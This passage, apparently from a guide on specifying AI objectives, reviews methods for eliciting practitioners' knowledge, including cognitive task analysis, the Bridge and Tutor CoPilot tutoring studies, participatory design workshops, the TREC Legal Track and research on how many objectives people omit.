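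Observation works less well for rare events, and an observer who sees a nurse pause at a bed may not know what she was thinking. Teams therefore often combine observation with interviews. Baxter's *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes preparations for FLORENCE, an expert system to help staff choose ventilator settings for newborn babies with breathing difficulties. The researchers first studied how people in the unit worked and then used the critical decision method. They worried that staff would reject a system that did not fit local practice, however good its advice.

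In a think-aloud session, a practitioner says what she is thinking while she works on a case. She has less time to tidy up the story than in an interview the following week, and she voices small judgements that she would soon forget. The method suits desk work such as marking essays or screening field reports. It works badly in a lesson or consultation, because the pupil or patient would hear everything, and it may slow or disrupt a skill that she normally uses without words. The observer should say little beyond reminding her to keep talking. Asking "why?" during the task prompts her to offer the kind of plausible theory that Nisbett and Wilson warn about.

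Emergencies are hard to observe, and nobody should have to think aloud during one, so simulation can help. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, reports on a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated high-risk incidents and then gave interviews about their decisions. The sample was unusually large for cognitive task analysis. Simulation can put different people through the same incident, so a team can compare their decisions directly, which is impossible when each person recalls a different incident.

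An interview remains the best choice for anything that unfolds over months. An observer would need to follow a vaccination campaign for a season to see why it failed, but its manager can go through the main decisions in an afternoon.

### How much experts leave out

People who use these methods often claim that experts omit about 70 per cent of what they know when they describe a task. The figure comes from small studies of medical procedures and fits only some kinds of knowledge. In one study, researchers compared transcripts of experts teaching a clinical procedure with a list of its 46 steps.

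| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Together the rows come to about 60 per cent. The figure for decisions matters most for specifying an objective, but it is based on only five steps. The experts explained how to carry out only about 13 per cent of the actions.

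In the same study, experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps when they recalled the procedure freely, and 31 when prompted with a cognitive task analysis. Even with the prompts, they left out about a third of the steps, which is a good reason to interview more than one person.

In an earlier study, researchers filmed three colorectal surgeons performing a colonoscopy and then interviewed them. From the interviews they drew up a checklist of 26 steps and a table of 16 decision points and other mental demands. When they compared the films with the checklist, they found that one surgeon had described only half of the "how-to" steps. The checklist leaves out any step that all three surgeons forgot to mention, so the surgeons may have omitted more than the comparison showed. But some of the omitted steps may be ones that any trainee already knows.

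*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt in the femoral artery: unaided recall, recall with a simulation, and cognitive task analysis. A team can run a similar test on its own practitioners. An extension service, for example, could ask one worker to describe how she advises farmers, then give her a realistic case, then take her through the four passes, and count the considerations each stage adds. If the last stage adds almost nothing, the service can skip the longer interviews.

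### How teachers' decisions became instructions for a model

One of the fullest examples of using elicitation to specify a language model's behaviour comes from mathematics tutoring. Online tutoring companies often employ novices, who tend to answer a pupil's mistake with "good try" or give the solution. In *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method called Bridge to get a model to respond as an experienced teacher would.

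The researchers worked with four mathematics teachers, three of whom had taught for more than eight years and the fourth for six. Two helped develop the method, at 50 dollars an hour, and the other two checked it. The researchers gave the first pair batches of about 20 real tutoring chats in which a pupil in the first to fifth grade had made a mistake. These two teachers rewrote the tutor's reply to make it more useful and caring. At regular meetings, a researcher then asked them what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why.

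Patterns appeared after four meetings. Before choosing a reply, the teachers guessed what the pupil was thinking. They also used the same technique for different purposes. For example, a question might hint at the mistake in one chat and test the pupil's understanding in another. The researchers turned these patterns into a sequence of three decisions, each with a list of options.

| Step | What the teacher decides | Some of the options |
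|---|---|---|
| A | What kind of error the pupil made | Guessed; misread the question; made a careless slip; has the right idea but is not quite there |
| B | Which strategy to use | Ask a question; give a hint; simplify the problem; provide a worked example |
| C | What the strategy is for | Diagnose the mistake; hint at it; motivate the pupil; get the pupil to elaborate |

The teachers tried these steps on new chats, and the researchers added, removed and split options until everyone was satisfied. Teachers then recorded their three decisions and wrote a reply for each of 700 examples. A developer who had only the replies would have to guess steps A and C, because teachers seldom state in a reply what they thought was wrong or what they hoped to achieve.

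One pupil, for example, thought that 15 minus 6 was 11. The novice tutor called this a good effort. GPT-4, with no decisions to guide it, congratulated the pupil as if the answer were correct. The teacher said that the pupil was close and counted down six numbers from 15 to reach 9.

To see whether the decisions helped, Wang and colleagues asked teachers outside the project to compare replies from various sources with the original tutor's. Three teachers rated each pair without knowing who or what had written each reply, on a scale from −2 (strongly favouring the tutor's reply) to 2 (strongly favouring the new one). The table gives the average over four questions: which reply was more useful, which was more caring, which sounded more human, and which they would rather use. Replies by the expert teachers scored 1.02.

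| Decisions given to the model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| The expert teachers' | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The model's own, made with the three steps | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

With the teachers' decisions, GPT-4 closed more than half of the gap to the experts. It did just as well when it followed the three steps and made its own choices, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing which things to decide. The choices still had to suit the pupil, since GPT-4 did worse with random ones than with no guidance. When raters judged which reply they would use, random decisions scored about two thirds lower than the teachers' decisions. The paper's abstract gives this drop as 97 per cent, which its table does not support.

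The results for the other models are less consistent. Wang and colleagues say that the experts' decisions significantly improved every model's overall score, but Llama-2's score fell slightly. When GPT-3.5 made its own decisions, it did worse than before because it nearly always chose to correct the mistake directly. All three models are now several generations old, and a current one may need less help to tell a guess from a slip.

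All the raters were teachers, and Wang and colleagues accept that pupils may have a different idea of what is caring or useful. They also warn that a three-step summary may leave out part of what the teachers know.

### What happened when tutors used it

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) later tested a tool based on Bridge with real pupils. Tutors could press a button during a chat to get three suggested replies, then edit a suggestion, ask for another or choose a different strategy from a list. The trial ran from late March to mid-May 2024 in a school district in the southern United States. It randomly assigned tutors to have the tool or to work as usual, and the final sample had 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils.

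Pupils had to pass a short test, called an exit ticket, to move on to the next topic. They passed in 62 per cent of sessions with tutors who didn't have the tool and 66 per cent of sessions with tutors who did. The gain was largest among pupils of the tutors the company had rated lowest, rising from 56 to 65 per cent. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about 20 dollars per tutor per year.

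The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the elicited knowledge contributed. Tutors in the comparison group had no AI tool, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the teachers' three steps from the effect of having a language model. A third group with an ordinary chatbot would have helped to separate the two.

The researchers originally registered end-of-year mathematics scores as their main outcome but found no significant improvement in them. They switched to the exit tickets because the company matched pupils with a different tutor each session, so most pupils had little exposure to the tool. Pupils' ratings of their tutors did not change either, including on whether the tutor cared how well they did.

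Interviews with 18 of the tutors revealed an omission in the teachers' framework. Some suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade, and tutors had to simplify them. None of Bridge's three steps concerns the level of language. The expert teachers presumably adjusted their wording to a child's age without thinking about it, so they never discussed it as a decision. A team should expect to find such omissions once people start using the system, even after months of careful work with experts.

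### Inferring the rules from decisions

If experts leave so much out, a team might do better to ignore their explanations and work from what they do. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Another is to give a language model many expert decisions and ask it to write down the rules. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the Bridge chats.

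They gave GPT-4o 320 of the chats, each with a reply by the novice tutor and one by an expert teacher, and told it to extract the thinking process of expert mathematics teachers. In one version they also limited it to three steps, as in Bridge. Without that limit, a typical result was an eight-step guide that included identifying the mistake, acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and ending with encouragement.

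In the first study, GPT-4o wrote replies to 122 new mistakes using different guides, then scored the replies out of 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Replies based on the unrestricted guide scored about 0.25 points higher on average than those based on Bridge's steps, and nearly 0.7 points higher than those written by the expert teachers.

In the second study, Cho and colleagues tested the guides on adults who had never tutored mathematics. They showed most of them one of the guides and asked each to reply to five mistakes. The final sample had 456 participants. The table shows how far their replies fell short of the experts' on the 10-point scale, this time counting only usefulness and caring.

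| Guidance for the novices | Average gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Bridge's three steps | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the chats, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the chats, with no limit | −0.09 |

Each average has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, but the last row differs from each of the others by a statistically significant amount. The model clearly benefited from seeing the experts' decisions, provided that it could choose its own format.

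The title still overstates the findings, because the advantage over Bridge came from replies that scored as more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either study. The guide's first step for novices is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of their replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". In the Tutor CoPilot trial, the researchers classed "That's a good try!" as a low-quality response because it gives the pupil no information about her attempt. The two papers therefore score similar behaviour in opposite ways, and neither shows which approach is better for pupils.

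The scoring adds to the doubt, because a language model gave all the scores in the main results. Cho and colleagues checked these scores against ratings by eight experienced tutors and found a rank correlation of 0.71 overall but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning. They had also changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that lead pupils to correct themselves. The expert teachers wrote their replies before this definition existed, and some of those replies, like the one that counted down from 15 to 9, gave the answer away. This may partly explain why the experts scored below the model.

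Cho and colleagues also tested replies based on ordinary teaching tips from two university websites. These scored about as well overall as replies based on the guide from the chats, though the guide did better on usefulness. When the model could search all 420 training chats, its replies scored higher overall than those based on either set of tips. But a person who had never taught could have guessed most of the guide's eight steps, which was the original complaint about asking experts what matters to them.

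The comparison with "experts themselves" is also narrower than it sounds. Bridge was one framework, which researchers built with four teachers, partly to label data, and did not design as a leaflet for beginners. The teachers also recorded their Bridge decisions for each chat as well as writing a reply, so the framework may have shaped the behaviour GPT-4o learned from.

The main findings held when Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5 did every step. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the guides were no better than no guidance. Guides based on one to three chats gave unstable results, while those based on larger samples consistently scored above the experts, with little gain from adding still more chats.

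Tutoring by chat is nearly ideal for this approach because the text contains nearly everything the tutor knows about the problem. Most practitioners' records leave out much more. Esther's visit reports would show a model that she recommended the hybrid for a third of the widow's field, but not that there was dust in the grain store, unless she had written it down. The model might then confidently infer some other rule that fits, such as that widows should plant less hybrid maize. Rules drawn from records also repeat the experts' bad habits.

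A team could sensibly use the method by having a model draft rules from past decisions and then asking practitioners to correct them. Practitioners will find it easier to correct a wrong rule than to write a right one from scratch, and cases where the actual decision differs from what the rule would give make good incidents for a critical decision interview. The team could also discuss the rules and these cases in a group workshop, or have practitioners comment on individual answers and build a rubric from the comments.

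### Interviews by a language model

The critical decision method is slow, and a service with 300 extension workers could not afford skilled interviewers for all of them. A language model could conduct the interviews instead. Cho and colleagues cite two projects from 2025, by Zuin and colleagues and by Kuks and colleagues, in which language models question employees to collect knowledge scattered across an organisation. They note that it is still unclear how well knowledge gathered with language models supports people's later decisions.

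A model can probably manage the passes of a critical decision interview because they follow a regular order. It can also work in the practitioner's own language and at a time that suits her. Noticing a gap in the story is harder. Esther's interviewer learned about the grain store because he asked what had happened between two events that seemed consecutive. A model that accepts her first account will produce a neat transcript of the official procedure. It may also bias her answers by offering examples. If it asks whether she was thinking about soil, rainfall or cost, she will probably choose one of these, and the team will record its own assumptions as hers.

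A small trial would show whether a model interviews well enough for a particular service. The team could randomly assign 20 extension workers to a human interviewer or a model, and give both interviewers the same four passes and the same time. Someone who doesn't know which interviewer conducted each interview would then count only the considerations that the current objective lacks and other extension workers recognise as real, since a raw count would favour whichever interviewer collects more words. If the model finds most of what the human finds, the service can use it for most interviews and keep the human interviewer for cases that remain puzzling. The team should tell workers when they are talking to a machine and who will read the transcript.

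## Workshops, mock-ups and prototypes

Interviews and observation show how practitioners work now. A new AI system will change that work, and practitioners often cannot say what they need from it until they have tried something like it. Participatory design gives them a rough version of the future system to use, criticise and alter. Esther, the invented extension worker, could not have told her interviewer how an advice app should behave, because she had never used one. If a developer handed her a cardboard phone at the edge of a field and asked her to advise a farmer with it, she might put it in her bag until she had looked at the grain store and asked after the family. The developer would then learn that giving advice as soon as she enters the size of the field is too early.

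Participatory design also gives practitioners a share in deciding what the team builds and whether it builds anything. In interviews, they answer questions and someone else decides what to do with the answers.

### Typographers and cardboard computers

The method began as a way for workers to gain a say over computers. In *Scandinavian Design*, the Swedish researcher Pelle Ehn traces it to the Norwegian computer scientist Kristen Nygaard's work with the Norwegian Metal Workers' Union. According to the design historian Maria Göransdotter (2024), employers in the 1970s hoped computers would let them hire unskilled people for work that experts had done. A Swedish law of 1976 gave unions the right to influence changes in working conditions, so employers had to negotiate over new systems. The unions could not negotiate well about machines they did not understand, so they asked researchers for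 help.

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the best-known of these projects, UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985. Newspapers were replacing manual typesetting and layout with computers, and the union wanted tools that would support its members' skills. Researchers from Sweden and Denmark worked with typographers and other graphic workers, using the newspapers *Aftonbladet* and *Information* as sites. They began with interviews, from which they drew diagrams of existing and future systems. Ehn reports that this was "not very successful". The work went better when designers and graphic workers visited printing plants and trade shows together, spent much time learning about each other's work, and began to design by trying things out.

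From 1982 they built mock-ups. A cardboard box with handwritten paper labels served as the computer, a slide projector supplied the screen image, and the laser printer was also made of cardboard. The graphic workers could then lay out a page as though the technology existed and say what was wrong as they worked.

Ehn explains why this worked by drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared using language to playing a game that people learn by joining in. A diagram of data flows belongs to the designers' game, so a typographer can only look on, but a mock-up of a page on a screen is close enough to his own work that he can take part at once. He shows the designers his skill by using it, so he doesn't have to put it into words. A mock-up can also separate what the work requires from habits that exist only because of the present tools. For instance, a typographer may not miss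 his scalpel but may find that he can't judge a page without seeing all of it.

UTOPIA served the people who took part in it. Göransdotter points out that the union's strategy was in effect to keep unskilled workers out of the trade by asking for tools that only experts could use well. Similarly, if an AI team lets teachers alone decide what a tutoring system should value, their criteria may be good for pupils, but some may mainly protect teachers.

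Few AI teams today work under a law like Sweden's. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use before certain risky kinds of processing, but only "where appropriate", and each organisation decides when that is.

### The future workshop

The futurist Robert Jungk and his colleague Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop so that ordinary citizens could take part in planning. Its three phases are critique, fantasy and implementation. It suits the start of a project, when the team can still change its mind about what the problem is.

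Suppose a company is building a system to mark school essays, and the system's objective is to match examiners' marks. The company invites eight teachers for a day. In the critique phase, each teacher writes complaints about marking on slips of paper, a few words per slip, and nobody disputes the complaints. The group then sorts the slips and votes on which matter most. The top two complaints are that pupils get their essays back after the class has moved on, and that they look at the mark and ignore the comments.

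In the fantasy phase, the teachers turn each complaint into its opposite and pretend that money, time and technology are no obstacle. They imagine that every pupil reads the comments and rewrites a paragraph before the next lesson, and that marks do not exist.

In the implementation phase, the group considers the obstacles again. Parents and the head teacher want marks, so the teachers cannot abolish them, but the system could hold back the mark until the pupil has revised the essay. The group then works out who would have to agree to this, how much lesson time it would take and what the company could try first.

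The company now knows that its objective leaves out whether comments arrive in time to be useful and whether pupils act on them. A system could agree perfectly with the examiners and still write comments that nobody reads. The teachers moved from discussing marking to discussing revision during the fantasy phase, which can look like a waste of an hour.

### Cooperative prototyping

Once there is something to try, designers and practitioners can build and change it together. A session might go as follows.

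1. The practitioner brings a real task, such as last week's field reports.
2. The designer brings a version rough enough to change in minutes. It can be paper, slides, or a screen behind which a colleague types the system's answers.
3. The practitioner does the task. When she hesitates, complains or finds a way round the system, they stop and talk about it.
4. They change the prototype on the spot and she tries again.
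5. Afterwards, the team sorts the changes. Some concern only the screen, while others show that a good answer differs from what the objective rewards.

The last step matters more for AI than it did for page layout. A cardboard mock-up shows how a system looks much better than how it behaves, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Designers who make up sample answers also tend to make up good ones. It is better to have practitioners work with printed outputs from a real model, including wrong and contradictory ones.

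### Group model building

Practitioners often know that raising one number will lower something else later. Group model building, a method from system dynamics (the study of how quantities affect one another over time), gets them to draw these effects. A facilitator writes the target variable in the middle of a board and asks what raises or lowers it, and what it affects in turn. Each answer becomes an arrow, marked plus if the two quantities move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. The group keeps going until some chains of arrows lead back to where they started, and then marks the quantities that nobody measures and the effects that take time.

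In an invented example, a district health office wants a system to schedule its nurses to vaccinate as many children as possible each month. Nurses, managers and mothers draw a diagram of the effects of sending nurses out to villages. Outreach raises vaccinations but leaves fewer nurses in the clinics. Waits there grow longer, families lose patience, and fewer bring their children to either place.

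The group can add rough numbers. The office has 20 nurse-days a month. It now spends half on outreach, where a nurse vaccinates 30 children a day, and half in clinics, where she vaccinates 20, so 500 children are vaccinated each month. The clinics need at least 5 nurse-days a month to stay open, so the system would assign 15 to outreach and 5 to clinics, raising the total to 550. The nurses guess that under this plan turnout everywhere would fall by 5 per cent a month.

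| Month | Present schedule | System's schedule | System's running lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 550 | +50 |
| 2 | 500 | 523 | +73 |
| 3 | 500 | 496 | +69 |
| 4 | 500 | 472 | +40 |
| 5 | 500 | 448 | −12 |
| 6 | 500 | 426 | −86 |

After a four-month pilot, the system would look like a success. The office could fix this by scoring vaccinations over a year, but that would still leave out the sick children who wait longer in the clinics, because no arrow leads from them back to the vaccination count. The objective needs to include them separately.

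The figure of 5 per cent is a guess, and a group can easily agree on a tidy diagram that is wrong. Before it changes anything, the office should compare the diagram's arrows with attendance records from months when nurses were away.

### Lawyers who defined what to search for

In American civil litigation, practitioners helped set an AI objective from the beginning. Each side in a lawsuit must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called discovery. When the US government sued the tobacco company Philip Morris, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months reading about 200,000 White House emails found by a keyword search. They had no time even to sample the other 19.8 million records. Jason Baron, director of litigation at the National Archives, worried most about relevant documents that the keywords had missed. He approached a research programme at the National Institute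 of Standards and Technology that compares search methods. This led to the Legal Track, a yearly exercise from 2006 to 2011 in which teams of computer scientists tried to automate the reading.

Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, reconstructed its history from 102 documents and seven interviews with its coordinators. They report that the needs of litigation affected what counted as success in several ways.

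Someone searching the web is usually happy with a few good results, but a lawyer often has to hand over every relevant document. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a system finds, and precision is the share of what it returns that is relevant. The coordinators put recall first from the start, and valued precision because it saves reading time. They reported the two together as an F measure, whose most common form, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), weights them equally. A system with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.5 scores 0.64, and so does one with recall of 0.5 and precision of 0.9, although the second misses half the relevant documents. A team that adopts a standard score should check that it preserves the priorities practitioners gave.

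The Legal Track also sampled the documents that every team had rejected. Similar exercises assessed only documents that at least one team had found, which hides any relevant documents that all the teams missed. Suppose that the teams together find 8,000 relevant documents, and that one team finds 6,000 of these, so its recall appears to be 75 per cent. The coordinators then read 2,000 of the million documents that everyone rejected and find 10 relevant ones, which suggests that there are about 5,000 in the whole million. The team's estimated recall falls to 6,000 out of 13,000, or 46 per cent. A count of 10 is small enough that the true total could easily be half the estimate or nearly double it. A hospital could use the same method to look for patients its alerts never flagged.

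Each year, lawyers wrote fictional lawsuits with requests such as all documents about placing tobacco products in films and television shows. The most important change came in 2008, when an experienced litigator began answering the teams' questions about what each request covered and making the final decision on whether the documents used for scoring were relevant. What a lawyer considers relevant can change as a case develops, so a written definition would not have been enough. The litigators said that some teams had no systematic plan for defining relevance and that others did not know what to ask. Several teams that had made little use of the litigators blamed this for their low recall.

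The exercise also led some of the litigators to doubt that human review should remain the standard for judging machines. Law students and professional reviewers had labelled the documents first, and in 2009 the litigators who checked these labels found "flagrant errors". A later article, which judges still cite, used the results to argue that software working with people could be more accurate than manual review. The article was not an independent assessment, because its first author had been both a coordinator of the exercise and one of the litigators.

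Delgado and colleagues doubt that every field could copy the Legal Track, which took years of work by many organisations. Lawyers and computer scientists had similar status, and the law already had rules about relevance and professional duty. Extension workers seldom have similar status to developers, or an established body of rules. The Legal Track also did little to involve groups that represent litigants.

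### How far participants reached into the system

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, apply the Scandinavian tradition to five recent cases. They chose cases that at least one of them already knew and present these as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how often the approach succeeds.

| Case | What participants changed or revealed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links to Wikipedia | The tool suggests places for links and leaves the editing to people | Five editors tried it, all with experience of AI development on Wikipedia |
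| Measuring LEGO pieces | The model had to recognise which way round a nearly symmetrical piece was lying | Researchers alone chose the AI methods |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | The company redrew its maps | The company owns the data |
| Language models in literature lessons | Pupils' labels train the model | It depends on a close partnership with one school |
| AI suggestions for designers | Designers wanted them early in a project and not later | It was a research prototype |

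In the LEGO case, the researchers learned from workshops with quality inspectors about their work that many measuring errors involved pieces that look almost the same from both ends. This became the problem the model had to solve. The inspectors also rejected augmented-reality glasses, and after some experiments the team built a display into the surface of the measuring table. Interviews might have revealed the problem with the pieces, but the inspectors could reject the glasses because they had seen them demonstrated.

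Many Wikipedia articles have no links leading to them, so readers rarely find them. Wikinsert colours the sentences in other articles where a link might fit, but it never edits anything. Elmqvist and colleagues say that the early design could have favoured automation and that discussion with editors led to a tool that assists them instead. They do not describe the discussion in detail. Wikipedia also has a strategy of using AI to support its volunteers rather than replace them, so the editors may have confirmed an existing policy. Choosing an assistant over automation still changes what the developers should reward, from making correct edits to saving editors time without making them careless.

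The farmers mainly changed how the system looked. The company's maps looked blurred because they showed probabilities, and farmers who were used to sharp weather maps might have taken the blur as a sign of poor quality. The company settled on maps that were sharper, but still somewhat blurred. This probably made the forecasts easier to accept, but a sharper map can also make a farmer too sure that it won't rain on his harvest. A team should treat a preference like this as evidence of what people will use, and test separately whether it leads to good decisions.

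Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that researchers usually decided the model designs, training methods and optimisation objectives. In the literature lessons, which came closest to an exception, pupils labelled the mood of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, and the project trained models on labels from several classes. Practitioners may be easiest to involve in labelling and choosing the problem, since neither requires them to understand how a model works.

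### Educators who took a system apart

In a September 2026 study, *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues asked 15 educators in one Midwestern American city how AI should help schoolchildren explore careers. Most worked in schools, and two were homeschooling parents. The educators rearranged the functions of a system that had not yet been built.

The researchers needed several attempts to find materials that worked. When asked what they wanted from AI, the early participants, who were educators, could describe their pupils' needs but knew too little about AI to say much more. Storyboards made the possibilities clearer, but participants' ideas then stayed close to the pictures. The researchers finally combined a five-minute video with an online board of movable cards, each standing for a function such as remembering a pupil's interests or summarising a conversation.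 Participants could rename, connect or remove the cards, and place them where pupils would see them, where teachers would, or behind the scenes. The researchers showed how the board worked with an example of how customers, waiters and kitchen staff depend on one another. Twelve educators finished a board, adding an average of about nine cards of their own.

Several boards and comments bear on whether a developer should reward such a system for quickly working out a pupil's interests and suggesting careers that match. One educator warned that pupils who felt they were taking a test would click through it and produce "junk data". Another wanted a timeline showing each time the AI drew a conclusion about a pupil's interests, and a third wanted to check these conclusions with the pupil. Others objected to narrowing a child's options early. A system that addressed these concerns would sometimes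 have to suggest careers that did not match anything the pupil had said.

The educators disagreed about whether the system should store pupils' interests between sessions. One kept the card for this feature, while another removed it because of school rules on data. A third suggested that pupils download their own record and bring it back, though he saw this might be a nuisance. If the researchers had asked whether the system should be personalised, all three might have said yes.

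Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each idea first came up before the video, in response to it or while using the board. This practice is worth copying because it helps to show which ideas the research team supplied. The study tested only proposals, and no students took part. Chen and colleagues note that teachers and students in earlier classroom studies have differed over how much control they want, so the educators' boards do not show what students want.

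### How workshops go wrong

A senior doctor or district manager who speaks first can determine the outcome of a workshop discussion. Signs of this are that nearly every item on the final list came from one or two people, or that the group agrees during the session but objects afterwards. It helps to have everyone write down their views before anyone speaks, and to meet front-line staff without their managers.

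Developers can also decide what the problem is before the workshop begins. Litigators on the Legal Track complained that some teams cared more about what a single technique could do than about finding everything a lawyer would need. A team has probably made this mistake if every option it presents is a version of the same product, or if complaints about anything else go onto a separate sheet that nobody reads again. Teams can reduce the risk by holding the critique phase before showing any design and by asking how people would solve the problem without AI.

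Some workshops produce only a list of wishes. Limbu, Angelica-Chounta and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting User Requirements for AI-Enhanced Learning Environments using a Participatory Approach*, held two rounds of workshops with teachers, trainers and policymakers, with five to eight people in each. Participants wanted personal attention for every learner, help in applying what they had learned, and a data-protection tool in every product. These requests are reasonable, but an engineer can't work out from them what to do when personal attention requires data that the law protects. Limbu and colleagues compared needs with expectations to look for contradictions. A facilitator can go further by asking participants to resolve the contradictions before they leave and, if they call every item essential, to say what they would give up.

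Even good findings may never reach the engineers. A month after the workshop, someone should be able to point to a line of the objective, a labelling instruction or a test case that changed because of it. If nobody can, the findings have probably gone no further than a report. The simplest remedy is to have the engineers who write the objective take part in the workshop. Physical objects can also help. When a sceptical board was deciding whether UTOPIA should continue, the head of the project passed round a bag of wooden computer mice that the team had just designed. The members were keen to handle them, and the board approved further work.

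### Whether participation can scale

These methods involve about a dozen people who know the same kind of work. A general-purpose model serves millions of people in every kind of work, and no workshop could represent them all. Elmqvist and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that training such a model can cost more than a billion dollars and do not think a community-based process could realistically overcome such barriers. They cite Suresh and colleagues, who describe a "participatory ceiling" on how much control communities can have over these models.

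One reply is to work at the level where someone adapts a general model to a particular job. Suresh and colleagues propose shared layers for each field between the general model and the finished product. This is nearly enough for a district health office, which can choose the instructions, examples and tests for its own system and have practitioners help write the rubric. It helps less when a farmer asks a general chatbot instead of using the extension service's version. It also leaves the underlying model unchanged. Creative professionals in the Scandinavian cases worried that shared models and data were making everyone's work look alike, a problem no single studio can correct.

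Young and colleagues answer that the scale of participation depends on investment. Companies spent heavily on the infrastructure that lets AI reach so many people, and participation would need its own funding. The best example so far may be a project by Nekoto and colleagues, in which people without formal training helped to produce translation data and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. But translation is a favourable case because speakers of a language mostly agree on whether a sentence is right, whereas farmers may not agree on how much risk an adviser should let them take.

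The Legal Track suggests another route, in which practitioners control a test that many developers use instead of meeting with each developer. A small number of litigators wrote the requests and ruled on the disputed documents, and the results influenced courts and law firms that had not taken part. Doctors or teachers could do something similar for general-purpose models, though companies would have to care about the scores.

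Elmqvist and colleagues cite a warning by Agnew and colleagues that having language models play the participants, though cheaper, gives only an illusion of inclusion. It is a particularly poor way to look for tacit knowledge, because teams hold workshops to find what nobody has written down, and a model can imitate an extension worker only from what people have written about the job.

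## Checking what is still missing and what cannot be written down

After weeks of interviews and workshops, a team's long list of considerations may still have large gaps, even though the team will probably feel that it is nearly complete. In experiments on decisions about their own lives, people left out about half of what mattered to them and noticed only when someone showed them the missing items.

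### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in an important decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible considerations, such as a school's location or the chance to meet interesting people, and ticked the ones relevant to them. They then matched the ticked items with their own lists. Any ticked item without a match was something they cared about but had not thought of.

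| Decision | People | Ticked as relevant | On their own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA (executives studying at weekends) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missed items were important. In the first study, 71 per cent of students had left out at least one of their own top five. The executives ranked their items a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Seventy-nine per cent of them had left out one of their top five, and 35 per cent had left out their most important item.

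The internship students were making the decision at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed more than half of the items. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated the items they missed 6.8 on average and the items they came up with themselves 7.4.

People may tick almost anything that sounds sensible. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added an item that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything they saw. The studies did not test whether a fuller list leads to better decisions.

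Experienced professionals did no better. Keeney interviewed 12 executives at Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen others, for around an hour each. He asked what the company should achieve for its customers, shareholders and other groups, then sent each executive a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 items. The average executive had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. The executives agreed as a group that the combined list was right, but they did not each mark which items they agreed with, so some may have left items out because they disagreed with them rather than because they overlooked them.

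### Which prompts help

In a second set of experiments, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people name more objectives. They first sorted each master list from the earlier data into four categories. Full-time MBA students had named an average of 2.6 objectives in their best category and 0.6 in their worst. If categories made no difference, the figures would have been about 1.8 and 1.4. People seem to think of several related objectives and overlook whole areas.

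Students missed more items when they saw examples first. One group saw four sample considerations before they began, three of them about reputation or ranking. They later recognised 10.8 items that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. Headings such as "personal costs" led students to write more, but they mostly described the same concerns in finer detail and missed as many items as the blank-page group.

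People did better on a second attempt if they believed they had left something out. In the largest experiment, 295 students each listed about six considerations for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests.

| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 |
| The same, with a warning that people usually list less than half | 2.77 |
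| The warning, and "add at least three" | 3.08 |
| The warning, and "add at least six" | 3.90 |
| The warning, and "add at least nine" | 4.87 |
| The warning, and four categories to consider | 3.56 |

The students rated the additions as highly as their first ideas. Four in five added nothing when given the plain request, which is a good reason not to end an interview with "Is there anything else?" The categories had no statistically significant advantage over the warning alone.

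The number of lines people add overstates their progress. In a smaller experiment, doctoral students added an average of 4.5 lines each on a second attempt, but these matched only 2.9 new items on the master list. Someone who has to find nine more considerations may split one into three.

### A procedure for filling the gaps

A development team can combine these findings with what it already does in workshops.

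1. Each person writes a list alone, with no examples and before any discussion.
2. The team tells everyone that first lists usually contain less than half of what matters, and asks them to try to double theirs. Bond and colleagues suggest this target.
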